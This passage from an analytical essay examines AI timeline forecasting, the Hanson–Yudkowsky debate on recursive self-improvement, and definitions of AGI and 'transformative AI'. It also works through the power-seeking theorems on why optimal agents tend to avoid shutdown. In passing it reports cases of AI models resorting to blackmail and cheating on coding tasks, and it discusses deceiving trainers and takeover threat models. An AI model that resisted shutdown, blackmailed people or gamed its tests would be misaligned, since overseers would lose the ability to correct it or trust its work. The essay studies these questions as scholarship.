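Laplace's rule sets p, the chance of success in the first trial, at 1/2, which is far too high for an ambitious research project. With one-year trials, someone in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. Two-year trials lower the 91% to 83%, and one-month trials raise it to 99%. Davidson avoided this by choosing p to match a judgment about a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success in the first century. Shorter trials then have a smaller p, so the forecast hardly changes.

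If a forecaster initially put the yearly chance of success at 1/300, or 0.33%, seventy years of failure lower it only to 0.27%. A very low forecast therefore mostly reflects what the forecaster believed before research began.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to choose p:

| Reference class | Reasoning | Suggested p | How informative he found it |
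|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years, but the list favours successes | above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | most |
| Technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | applying a high p to all of them would predict too many breakthroughs in a decade | below 1/100 | weakly |
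| Technologies that transformed work and society | there have been perhaps two | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | this is roughly how often an open one is solved in a given year | about 1/170 | least |

He combined these by judgment, without a formula, and favoured a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He added that someone else could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

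In 2021 this central estimate gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rose to 8% when Davidson defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total AI research, and to 15% when he defined it as a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so he expected many such trials by 2036. His overall estimate was 8%, and other choices he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. An analyst who uses the method therefore has to choose both a reference class for p and a definition of a trial.

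A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the work, called the model useless because a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that we can ignore the trials and read the result as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. He also tested a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. This model gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades its estimates were within a factor of two of the original model's.

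More seriously, as Davidson acknowledged, the method ignores all evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. It suits someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI hasn't arrived. Anyone who has used a recent language model knows much more and has good reason to revise the 2.6% estimate.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

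Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson started from the history of growth, which he saw as long, steady periods interrupted by a few sudden accelerations, when animal brains, humans, farming and industry appeared. Extending the pattern, he thought another acceleration might be due within a century, after which the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. This was a bold forecast, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. But he doubted that one machine or team would keep the gains for itself. Early life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but farming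 and industry spread more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking between competitors.

Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s used computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood how powerful computers could be earlier than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small group of AIs would be different.

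Yudkowsky distrusted extrapolating a trend after its causes change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depends on human engineers who think at human speed. He expected progress to accelerate if minds a million times faster took over their work. He accepted that engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before its first launch, because they understand each part precisely, and that the record of past projects usually predicts the next one better than its plan does. But for something truly new, he thought we could only picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favored one side. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

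### Socrates and the hammer

Hanson replied that all reasoning about new things uses abstractions, descriptions that keep some properties of a thing and drop the rest. Which abstraction is useful depends on the question. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length and the mass of its head, but to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, we need to know its length and whether it conducts electricity. A hammer and a mask with similar colours are relevantly similar if we're choosing something to hang on a wall. Hanson claimed that the study of economic growth provides suitable abstractions for reasoning about the creation of machine minds, and that by those standards humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar.

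Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, objected that people who draw an abstraction have already decided which things to group together for prediction, so putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one name almost completes Hanson's argument at the start. He asked where the grouping came from, and contrasted two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One person may expect it because other humans who drank hemlock died. Another may know Socrates' biochemistry and how organic molecules behave, and predict that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the connections between his nerves and muscles. The second person could make this prediction even if nobody had drunk hemlock, and could also say which kinds of creature would survive it.

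A reader complained that one of these predictions sounded like a five-year-old's and the other like a college graduate's, and asked how much we know about the mechanics of self-improving AI. The example is weak on this point because the biochemist has seen the behavior of many other molecules, but nobody has comparable experience with the parts of a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky was right to ask for a reason behind the grouping, but Hanson did give one. He said he was grouping systems whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge and whose growth suddenly speeds up because a new kind of feedback becomes possible. This description fits farming, industry and the imagined AI, but it could still leave out something decisive, such as how fast the researchers think.

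### Testing abstractions on familiar cases

Hanson's rule was to test abstractions on familiar things before applying them to unfamiliar ones. New theories are easy to invent, so someone who explains Einstein's great insights should check whether the explanation also works for ordinary insights. Hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing the abstractions of growth economics with data and with one another. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was asking people to believe theories of his own that nobody had tested this way.

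Yudkowsky asked which abstractions, tested before humans existed, could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson admitted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether Hanson was following his own rule. In a 1998 paper, Hanson had modelled an economy in which machines could replace workers, but he treated the machines only as an ever cheaper supply of labour and didn't consider that they might think faster than people. Yudkowsky argued that a hundred times as many researchers may achieve much less than the same researchers with a hundred times as long to work, because scientific ideas build on earlier ones. Hanson replied that economists start with a single measure of labour that combines the number of workers, their speed and their training, but he agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed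 of researchers separately.

Yudkowsky's point limits what Hanson's rule can achieve. A model may pass every test on past data because some variable never changed, and those tests can't show what will happen once it changes. For example, every economy on record relied on workers with human brains. But this limit doesn't make an untested model any better, and Yudkowsky's had even less data behind it.

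### When the mechanism is a guess

A causal story can be as speculative as an analogy, even when part of it is true. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

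Yudkowsky's mechanism is a loop in which an AI improves its own design, becomes a better designer, and so finds further improvements. The result depends on how many further improvements each one leads to, on average. Yudkowsky uses the symbol k for this kind of number, which physicists also use for nuclear chain reactions. If k is below 1, a first batch of improvements eventually leads to a total of

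first batch × 1 / (1 − k)

With k at 0.5, 100 improvements grow to a total of 200, and with k at 0.9 they grow to 1,000. If k stays at 1 or above, the process continues until something else stops it. We can't tell what k is from the description of the loop.

Yudkowsky argued for a high value using evidence from evolution. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same architecture, so he inferred that evolution had not needed vastly more effort for each gain in intelligence. Hanson thought this was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns, since people tend to find the easy improvements first. He also compared the theory to business plans that promise explosive sales, because such growth is easy to model but few companies grow a thousandfold.

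Hanson added that such feedback is common. For example, better transport lets an economy specialise more, which leads to better transport. Yudkowsky thought an AI's loop was different because its output changes the design of the designer itself. The structure does differ, but we can't infer the value of k from that. Unlike a list of past accelerations, the causal model identifies something worth measuring.

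### Can any evidence count against the theory?

Some critics think that arguments about superintelligence have become impossible to refute. If a sceptic points out that new technologies have rarely led to disaster, defenders of these arguments reply that superintelligence belongs to no earlier class, and if the sceptic mentions an obstacle, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. Since nobody has specified the system in detail, defenders can always find some way it differs from a precedent. The critics add that experts with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet contributed to the economy, so predictions about unprecedented systems should be even less reliable.

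This last argument also counts against confident predictions that AI will be safe. One reply to the critics is that history helps with some questions more than others. Past technologies may be a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy. But it is weak evidence about AI that electricity and television did not automate all intellectual work, because neither had a comparable mechanism for doing so.

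*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Barnett and his colleagues aren't neutral, since all three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained with methods like today's will develop alien preferences and, once they are powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect. Barnett and his colleagues think a credible theory should also make predictions about the systems we have, though they don't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never appeared in its training, and they rarely if ever find it plotting to kill everyone.

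Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. The comparison depends on a base rate. We trust the cookies because we know of many coworkers and very few poisoners, but we have no such record for AI systems more capable than the people testing them.

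Suppose a pessimistic and an optimistic theory of AI start out equally likely. A test has a 90% chance of finding only good behaviour if the pessimistic theory is true, and a 95% chance if the optimistic one is. If the test finds only good behaviour, the probability of the pessimistic theory falls from 50% to 49%. If it finds bad behaviour, the probability rises to 67%. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence against their view, but they can't dismiss it entirely if they count bad behaviour in their favour.

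They do count it, and their online appendix lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that these are human failings, so they fit a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but a commenter noted that motives don't have to be alien to be dangerous. A superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences could also cause a disaster.

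Another commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour requires abilities that current models lack, such as devising a workable strategy for deceiving their trainers, so its absence now proves little. The argument is logically sound, so people have to judge the theory largely by its premises. They can test some premises on existing models, for example by checking whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

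The most practical disagreement is about how much warning people will have. Yudkowsky and Soares think that safety methods developed on AIs too weak to defeat us must work the first time they are used on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, with AIs that, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but can't take over the world. People could use that period to find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes. Its length depends on how fast AI improves, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

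### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They also expect delays because companies have to turn new methods into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them. Safety testing adds further delay in medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm.

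Calling AI a "normal technology" therefore assumes a causal model, which critics can question. AI may spread faster than electricity did because people already own the phones and computers they need to use it. A more serious objection is that an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for factories or hospitals to change. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes research speeding up inside one leading company well before most of the economy has adapted. In that case, the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe would slow AI's uses in medicine but not the development of more capable AI. But research has delays too. Large experiments take time, and developers learn about many faults only when people use their products.

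### AI systems that do AI research

Yudkowsky's theory of self-improvement was more falsifiable than his critics suggest, because in December 2008 he listed outcomes that it ruled out. His theory predicted that an AI would not improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. It also predicted that programmers would not be able to push an AI well past that level while it kept improving smoothly and never understood its own workings well enough to take off. He also ruled out what he took to be Hanson's forecast, in which many specialised AIs trade skills and improve together with the rest of the economy. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, and said this would count somewhat against him.

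For most of their history, language models developed in roughly that unlikely way. As Barnett and colleagues point out, models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became much easier to control because OpenAI kept releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. Several companies also have similarly capable models, which fits Hanson's view that information leaks. But Hanson guessed that emulations of human brains would come before directly programmed AI, and they haven't. The leading models are also general, as Yudkowsky thought any AI with human-like research ability would have to be.

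Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within one AI partly because the AI programs of 2008 couldn't exchange what they had learned. He said this argument depended on conditions not changing drastically. They have changed, since developers can now train one model on another's output or start from a model someone else has published.

AI systems also do some AI research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described an early example, AlphaEvolve, a program that uses the company's Gemini language models to write and improve code. It made one component of the software for training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. This was a version of Yudkowsky's loop, because Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models, but the gain was small. AI companies have since given their models a larger role in AI research.

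The share of research that AI does can be a misleading measure of how much faster the research goes. Suppose AI does three quarters of a project ten times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes

0.75/10 + 0.25 = 0.325

of the original time, so it goes about three times as fast. Even if AI did its three quarters instantly, the project would go only four times as fast. The remaining quarter might consist of long experiments or decisions that people want to make themselves. A lasting threefold speed-up would still be enormous.

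Faster research doesn't show that k is above 1 either. To find out, we would have to check whether each generation of models leads to a larger improvement in the next, with the same number of researchers and the same amount of computing power. Companies tend to increase both, so we can't tell from the overall pace of progress how much is due to AI and how much to money. Comparing companies could also help decide between Hanson and Yudkowsky. On Hanson's view, competitors should keep up with the leader as methods spread, whereas on Yudkowsky's, the leader should pull away once its models can develop new theories of AI as well as human researchers do.

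The merging system would make it easier for the leader to pull away. Yudkowsky thought that even AIs running identical code would struggle to exchange knowledge directly unless someone had designed them to do so. The merging system can do this by definition, and a competitor would not automatically receive what its copies learn. How much this matters depends on how long competitors would take to build a similar system. The time they took to match earlier advances in AI is a usable reference class. Its main weakness is that human researchers did most of the work in those cases, and the merging system might work faster.

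## Replacing a familiar name with an explicit definition

Forecasters can't choose a reference class for the merging system, or build a causal model of it, until they have described it. A familiar name is a poor description, because it also suggests properties that nobody has argued for. The alternative is an explicit definition, a list of properties that fixes what a word covers in an argument, with nothing assumed beyond the list. The method has five steps:

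1. Drop the familiar name and its synonyms.
2. List the assumed properties.
3. Derive only what follows from the list.
4. Mark every conclusion that needs a further property, and write that property down.
5. Ask whether anyone could build a system that fits the list.

Geometry students work this way. They may draw a triangle to help them think, but if they're told only that it's a triangle, they can't assume it's equilateral because it looks that way in the drawing.

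### Carnap and Yudkowsky on replacing words

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a closely related method, explication, in a 1950 book on probability. It replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. Explication begins with examples that show which use of the old concept is at issue, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap. "True", for instance, means different things in "a true sentence" and "a true friend". The new concept should be exact, similar enough to the old one to serve its purpose, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as those requirements allow. It can still differ greatly from the old one. For example, ordinary speech once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because this made the concept of fish more useful.

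The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example. Since 2006 astronomers have required a planet to orbit the sun, to have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last test, so it is no longer classed as a planet, but the new definition didn't change its mass, temperature or any other physical property.

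Sometimes one word needs two definitions. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a theory when it makes the theory probable, or when it only makes the theory more probable than before. Evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1% to 10% confirms it only in the second sense. Carnap showed that mixing the two senses produces an apparent proof that every statement confirms every other.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing ordinary concepts with scientific ones changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear in a more precise one. Either can be right, depending on the problem. Someone who asks whether the merging system is a person may want to know whether it would be wrong to delete it. A lawyer who replies that "person" means anything that can own property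 has changed the subject.

Yudkowsky took his version from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In the example from *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air and Barry says that nobody has an experience of hearing, so they no longer disagree. The exercise can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that describing it without words like "computers" or "think" might show that they expected very different things.

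Carnap wanted better terms, whereas Yudkowsky advises people to try doing without a term before they define it. Long arguments need short names, so in practice people have to do both. They can first describe the system in plain words and then choose a label for that description.

### The merging system, step by step

Dropping "person", "team", "tool" and "company" leaves four assumptions about the merging system:

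- **A.** It is a computer program that does scientific research.
- **B.** It runs as thousands of copies at once, each working on its own part of a problem.
- **C.** It merges what the copies learn back into one.
- **D.** It has no aim that outlasts its current task.

Some of these words still carry associations. "Aim" might suggest a feeling of wanting, but here it only has to mean an outcome the system chooses its actions to bring about. "Merge" leaves a larger choice unspecified. The copies could write their results in a shared file, which keeps each finding separate and lets an engineer remove a wrong one. Or a program could average the numbers inside the copies' neural networks, and then it might be impossible to locate any individual finding.

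Here is what follows from the list, and what doesn't:

| Conclusion | Support in the list | Further property needed |
|---|---|---|
| It needs computing hardware | A | none |
| Copies can hold different information between merges | B and C | none |
| Switching it off between tasks frustrates no aim | D | none |
| Stopping a copy before a merge destroys its findings | B and C, in part | nobody has saved the copy's data |
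| It resists shutdown during a task | D allows this but doesn't imply it | it can notice and prevent a shutdown, and acts to do so |
| Its copies compete with one another | none | one copy can gain what another loses |
| It suffers when someone deletes a copy | none | it can suffer |
| It is harmless between tasks | none | nothing it started continues without it |

The extra assumption is easiest to miss in the conclusion about stopping a copy. An ordinary program can save its state and resume later, so a shutdown might destroy nothing, even just before a merge.

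Assumption D is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't limit the length of a task. If someone asks the system to keep a city's water safe, the task may never end. The system would then have a permanent aim and still satisfy D. Anyone who wants to rely on D should add a time limit, such as one month per task.

We can now return to whether the system is one thing or many. Before a merge it has thousands of separate stores of information, and afterwards it has one. It has one aim if every copy works for the whole result, and thousands if each works only for its own part. The list doesn't specify which. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) shows how an answer can follow from definitions alone. It builds up from "object" to "agent" one property at a time, then defines an organisation as a collection of agents that is itself an agent. By these definitions, the merging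 system is both one agent and many if each copy has a goal and the whole system has one too. That answer is consistent, but a judge couldn't use it to decide how many defendants there are.

Rosenbloom treats intelligence the same way. His minimal level requires only choosing the best actions for one's goals, the next adds lifelong learning, and the fullest adds language, feelings, self-awareness and more. The merging system might well reach the level that includes learning, but the list gives no reason to think the system has feelings. Nor does the list settle who is responsible for harm, which is for legislators to decide.

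Developers can already do some of what such a system requires. Copying programs and sharing notes are routine. Developers can also average networks that started out identical and then had different training, though this might fail for thousands of copies that had spent weeks on unrelated problems. Assumption D is the most doubtful, because developers train a model rather than writing its aims into it, and must then infer the aims from its behaviour. They could build a system that satisfies A, B and C but only appears to satisfy D. If the last merge comes after the task has ended, the system has no aim left that would lead it to merge, so the merge must count as part of the task or a separate program must carry it out.

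### What a definition can fix

The merging system's definition describes its structure. Researchers have also defined future AI by its performance, its effects, its capacities or the job it does. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took performance as their starting point in 2007, when they defined the intelligence of any possible machine as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

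| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | the system, treated as a rule that chooses each action from everything it has observed so far |
| μ (mu) | an environment, such as a maze, that answers actions with observations and rewards |
| E | all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward the system can expect in μ |
| K(μ) | the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ |
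| Υ (upsilon) | the system's intelligence |

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A system with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. A system with expected rewards of 0.4 and 1 scores about 0.081. The first system is more intelligent by this definition, even though the second does perfectly in the complex environment.

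Nobody can calculate the full score, since no program can find K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Because the rewards come from the environment, a high score shows that a system can pursue many goals but not which goal it would pursue on its own. The formula assumes a single system that chooses one action at a time, so an analyst would have to decide whether the merging system is one system or many before scoring it.

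In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on a system's effects, so a modest program would qualify if enough people used it well, even if a more capable one that never left the laboratory did not. The definition helps people discuss how much society might change, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular system is safe to switch on, because nobody can be sure the system qualifies until its effects have occurred.

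Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wanted to know whether AI that seeks power could threaten humanity. His 2021 report therefore concerns systems with the capacities his argument needs:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
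- Strategic awareness means that this model represents reasonably well what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

A system without strategic awareness might never work out that avoiding shutdown would help it. The definition doesn't require consciousness or a human-like mind, so a critic can't refute the argument by showing that computers lack them.

Other definitions describe the work a system can do. In 2021 Karnofsky described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a much lower bar for an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements,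 it had reached this level.

The merging system could meet some of these definitions and fail others:

| Definition | Would the merging system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | only if its discoveries changed society enough |
| Carlsmith's definition | possibly, but nothing in A to D implies strategic awareness |
| PASTA | only if it could do every necessary step, including physical experiments |
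| Automated research intern | yes, if it can do such tasks under human direction |

### When is being switched off the best option?

A definition can also support a proof about systems nobody has built. Suppose a system can end up permanently in one of four states. It is switched off in one and keeps running in different ways in the other three. Each state has a reward drawn independently at random from the same distribution, and ties are unlikely enough to ignore. The system chooses the state with the highest reward.

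There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank four end states, all equally likely. Being switched off comes first in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them, or one in four. In the other 18, the system keeps running, although we never assumed that it fears death or wants to survive. With n end states, the chance that being switched off comes first is 1/n.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

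Their results don't require random rewards. Given any list of rewards, such as 3 for being switched off and 2, 1 and 0 for the other states, we can consider all 24 ways of assigning these numbers to the four states. Being switched off gets the 3 in only six of them. In their terminology, one option beats another for "most" reward functions if it wins at least as many of these reassignments as it loses, whatever numbers we start with. The proof swaps the reward for being switched off with that of another state. This turns every case where being switched off is best into one where the other state is best, so being switched off can't win more often than that state does.

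"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. An agent that has shut down can't reach any other state, while one that stays on can usually settle in any of several. For example, a Pac-Man player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by turning away. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

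Turner and colleagues define the "power" of a state as, roughly, the best future reward the agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a system that is already off gets 1/2 on average, while one that can still choose among the three running states gets the largest of three draws, which averages 3/4.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help with many of his own goals, he observes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they call this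 a conjecture. Under the fourth step of the method, the conjecture needs a further property, such as a conflict between the agent's aims and other people's control of resources.

### Trained systems and random rewards

Turner and colleagues accept the objection that real systems are neither optimal nor given random rewards. Even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and designers usually try to specify a good reward. Turner and colleagues reply that the field is working towards optimal policies and that they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They add that rewards which don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

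According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory in 2022 to a broad class of "retargetable" decision-makers, which someone can redirect from one goal to another. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

In the four-state example, the one-in-four chance of being switched off comes from treating all four states alike, so it doesn't depend on the system choosing optimally. Suppose the system picks at random between the two states with the highest rewards. Being switched off is one of these two in 12 of the 24 assignments, and the system then picks it half the time, so the chance is still one in four. A system that always picked the worst state would also end up off in a quarter of cases.

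This makes the objection about random rewards more serious, because developers don't treat all states alike. They can train a system to accept shutdown. Suppose this succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the ranking to chance. The system then prefers to be switched off in 95% + 5%/4, or about 96%, of cases. The 95% is invented, and only evidence about training could supply the real figure. *The Veto Variable* reports that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, so even knowing the rewards used in training might not be enough. The theorems give developers a reason to check that their training has worked, but they can't show that it has failed.

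Thorstad objects to counting states by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then solve the shutdown problem by offering the system enough trivial choices, such as which sheep to count. If a clever agent would instead see all of these states as much the same, then the number of states was a poor guide in the first place.

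We can see the effect in the four-state example by describing "off" in different ways while keeping the three running states:

| Description of being switched off | Chance that it is the best option |
|---|---|
| One state | 25% |
| Two states, and the system chooses between them | 40% |
| Six states, and the system chooses among them | 67% |
| Two states, and a coin toss decides between them | 19% |

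The last figure assumes that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the system goes by the average of the two. Extra versions of "off" make it more attractive only if the system can choose among them and cares about the difference. A defender of the theorems can reasonably say that a real shutdown takes this choice away, but then needs to know what the system cares about, which you can't learn by counting states.

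For the merging system, assumption D replaces random rewards. Between tasks the system has no aim, so the four states rank equally. During a task, being switched off ranks below every state in which the task gets done, unless a saved copy could finish it later. If avoiding shutdown has no downside, the best plan then avoids it every time, not just in three cases out of four.

### Old associations in a new term

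A new term can bring back the assumptions that people dropped with the old one. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, Yudkowsky warns against inventing a simple new phrase that plays the same role as the forbidden word. For example, "power" in the theorems means a good position for achieving one's goals, but many readers will think of power over people. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in the technical sense to benefit humanity or save the whales.

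"Automated research intern" has the same problem. An intern is one junior person who gradually learns the job and goes home in the evening, and none of this is in OpenAI's definition. We can test for such associations by replacing the term with a meaningless one. "The intern will need less supervision after a few months" sounds natural, but "System Q will need less supervision after a few months" makes us ask why. "The merging system" may also carry an association, that of harmony among the copies, although a merge can overwrite a correct result with a wrong one.

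### Definitions that describe nothing

The writer Venkatesh Rao argues in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* that people who fear superintelligence have not described anything coherent. He accepts that AI poses ordinary engineering risks, such as drones that kill efficiently or programs that misread X-rays. But he thinks the special fear of AI comes from imagining "super" versions of traits we see in ourselves, such as intelligence and intention. In his view, a sentence about superintelligence may be grammatical and still make no sense, like "water is triangular".

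Rao sets two conditions for the idea of such a being to make sense. It must have experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, and those experiences must connect it to the world more richly than ours connect us. He grants that if someone gradually replaced a salamander's brain cells with circuits that did the same job, the resulting robot might still have experiences. He doesn't grant this to GPT-3, an early language model, because he thinks internet text provides no coherent world in which a self could form. He considers a robot with a body a better candidate.

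Rao's best argument is against extrapolating from one ability to intelligence in general. People notice that a Go program looks further ahead than a human player and infer that general intelligence can keep increasing. By that standard, Rao says, a printed bus timetable would count as thinking a thousand moves ahead. A rising score on one measure doesn't show that a general trait is increasing, so anyone who defines superintelligence as "more of whatever humans have" should say which abilities they mean.

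The demand for experience is much less convincing. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require it, because a system could plan and gain control of computers whether or not it felt anything. One reader asked Rao about AI with robot bodies that could make plans, invent technology and change course when a plan failed. The reader asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build it, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to, and disagreed with all three. Rao allows in his essay that a robot of this kind might pose a coherent problem, but he puts the chance at about that of discovering real ghosts. He needed an argument for that estimate, since showing that some descriptions are incoherent doesn't show that a coherent one is improbable.

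Some definitions describe things that could not exist. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, so no machine could fit the definition "an AI that can solve any well-defined problem." AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would achieve the highest possible score on the formula for intelligence, but no computer can run it. People can still learn from AIXI, as engineers learn from frictionless surfaces, but only if they recheck each conclusion for systems that can only approximate it.

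### Value judgments inside a definition

A definition may look technical but depend on a view about what matters. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) finds such views throughout the definitions of AGI. It argues that calling behaviour "intelligent" both describes and praises it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves the praise.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This measures the importance of work by what people pay for it, so a parent's unpaid care for a child doesn't count. Another proposal would test whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Morris and colleagues,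 leaves out physical tasks. Different machines would meet each of these definitions, and the choice of definition could steer research towards the machines that meet it.

Even a definition meant only to provide a common language can contain such choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give *Levels of AGI* as an example. The paper is meant to help people compare systems, but it rejects the money-making test partly because that test might create safety risks. That may be a good reason, but it is a judgment about which risks matter.

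A choice about what to measure can also hide a danger. Most AI tests examine one model working alone, so testing a single copy of the merging system could miss what thousands of copies can do together. The usual definitions also treat intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. An alternative definition would count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, so refusing a pointless task would be a sign of intelligence.

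Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept values in a definition, but they want people to state them openly and want those whom AI might harm to have a say. A definition that reflects values can still allow factual answers. Choosing to define AGI by profit is a value judgment, but people can then check the accounts to see whether a system turned $100,000 into $1 million.

### The dispute over AGI in 2025 and 2026

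The argument over whether AGI has arrived is a good test of the method. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle what AGI means by requiring an AI to match the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult across ten abilities. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the score, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5 scored less than 60% overall and got 0% for storing long-term memories.

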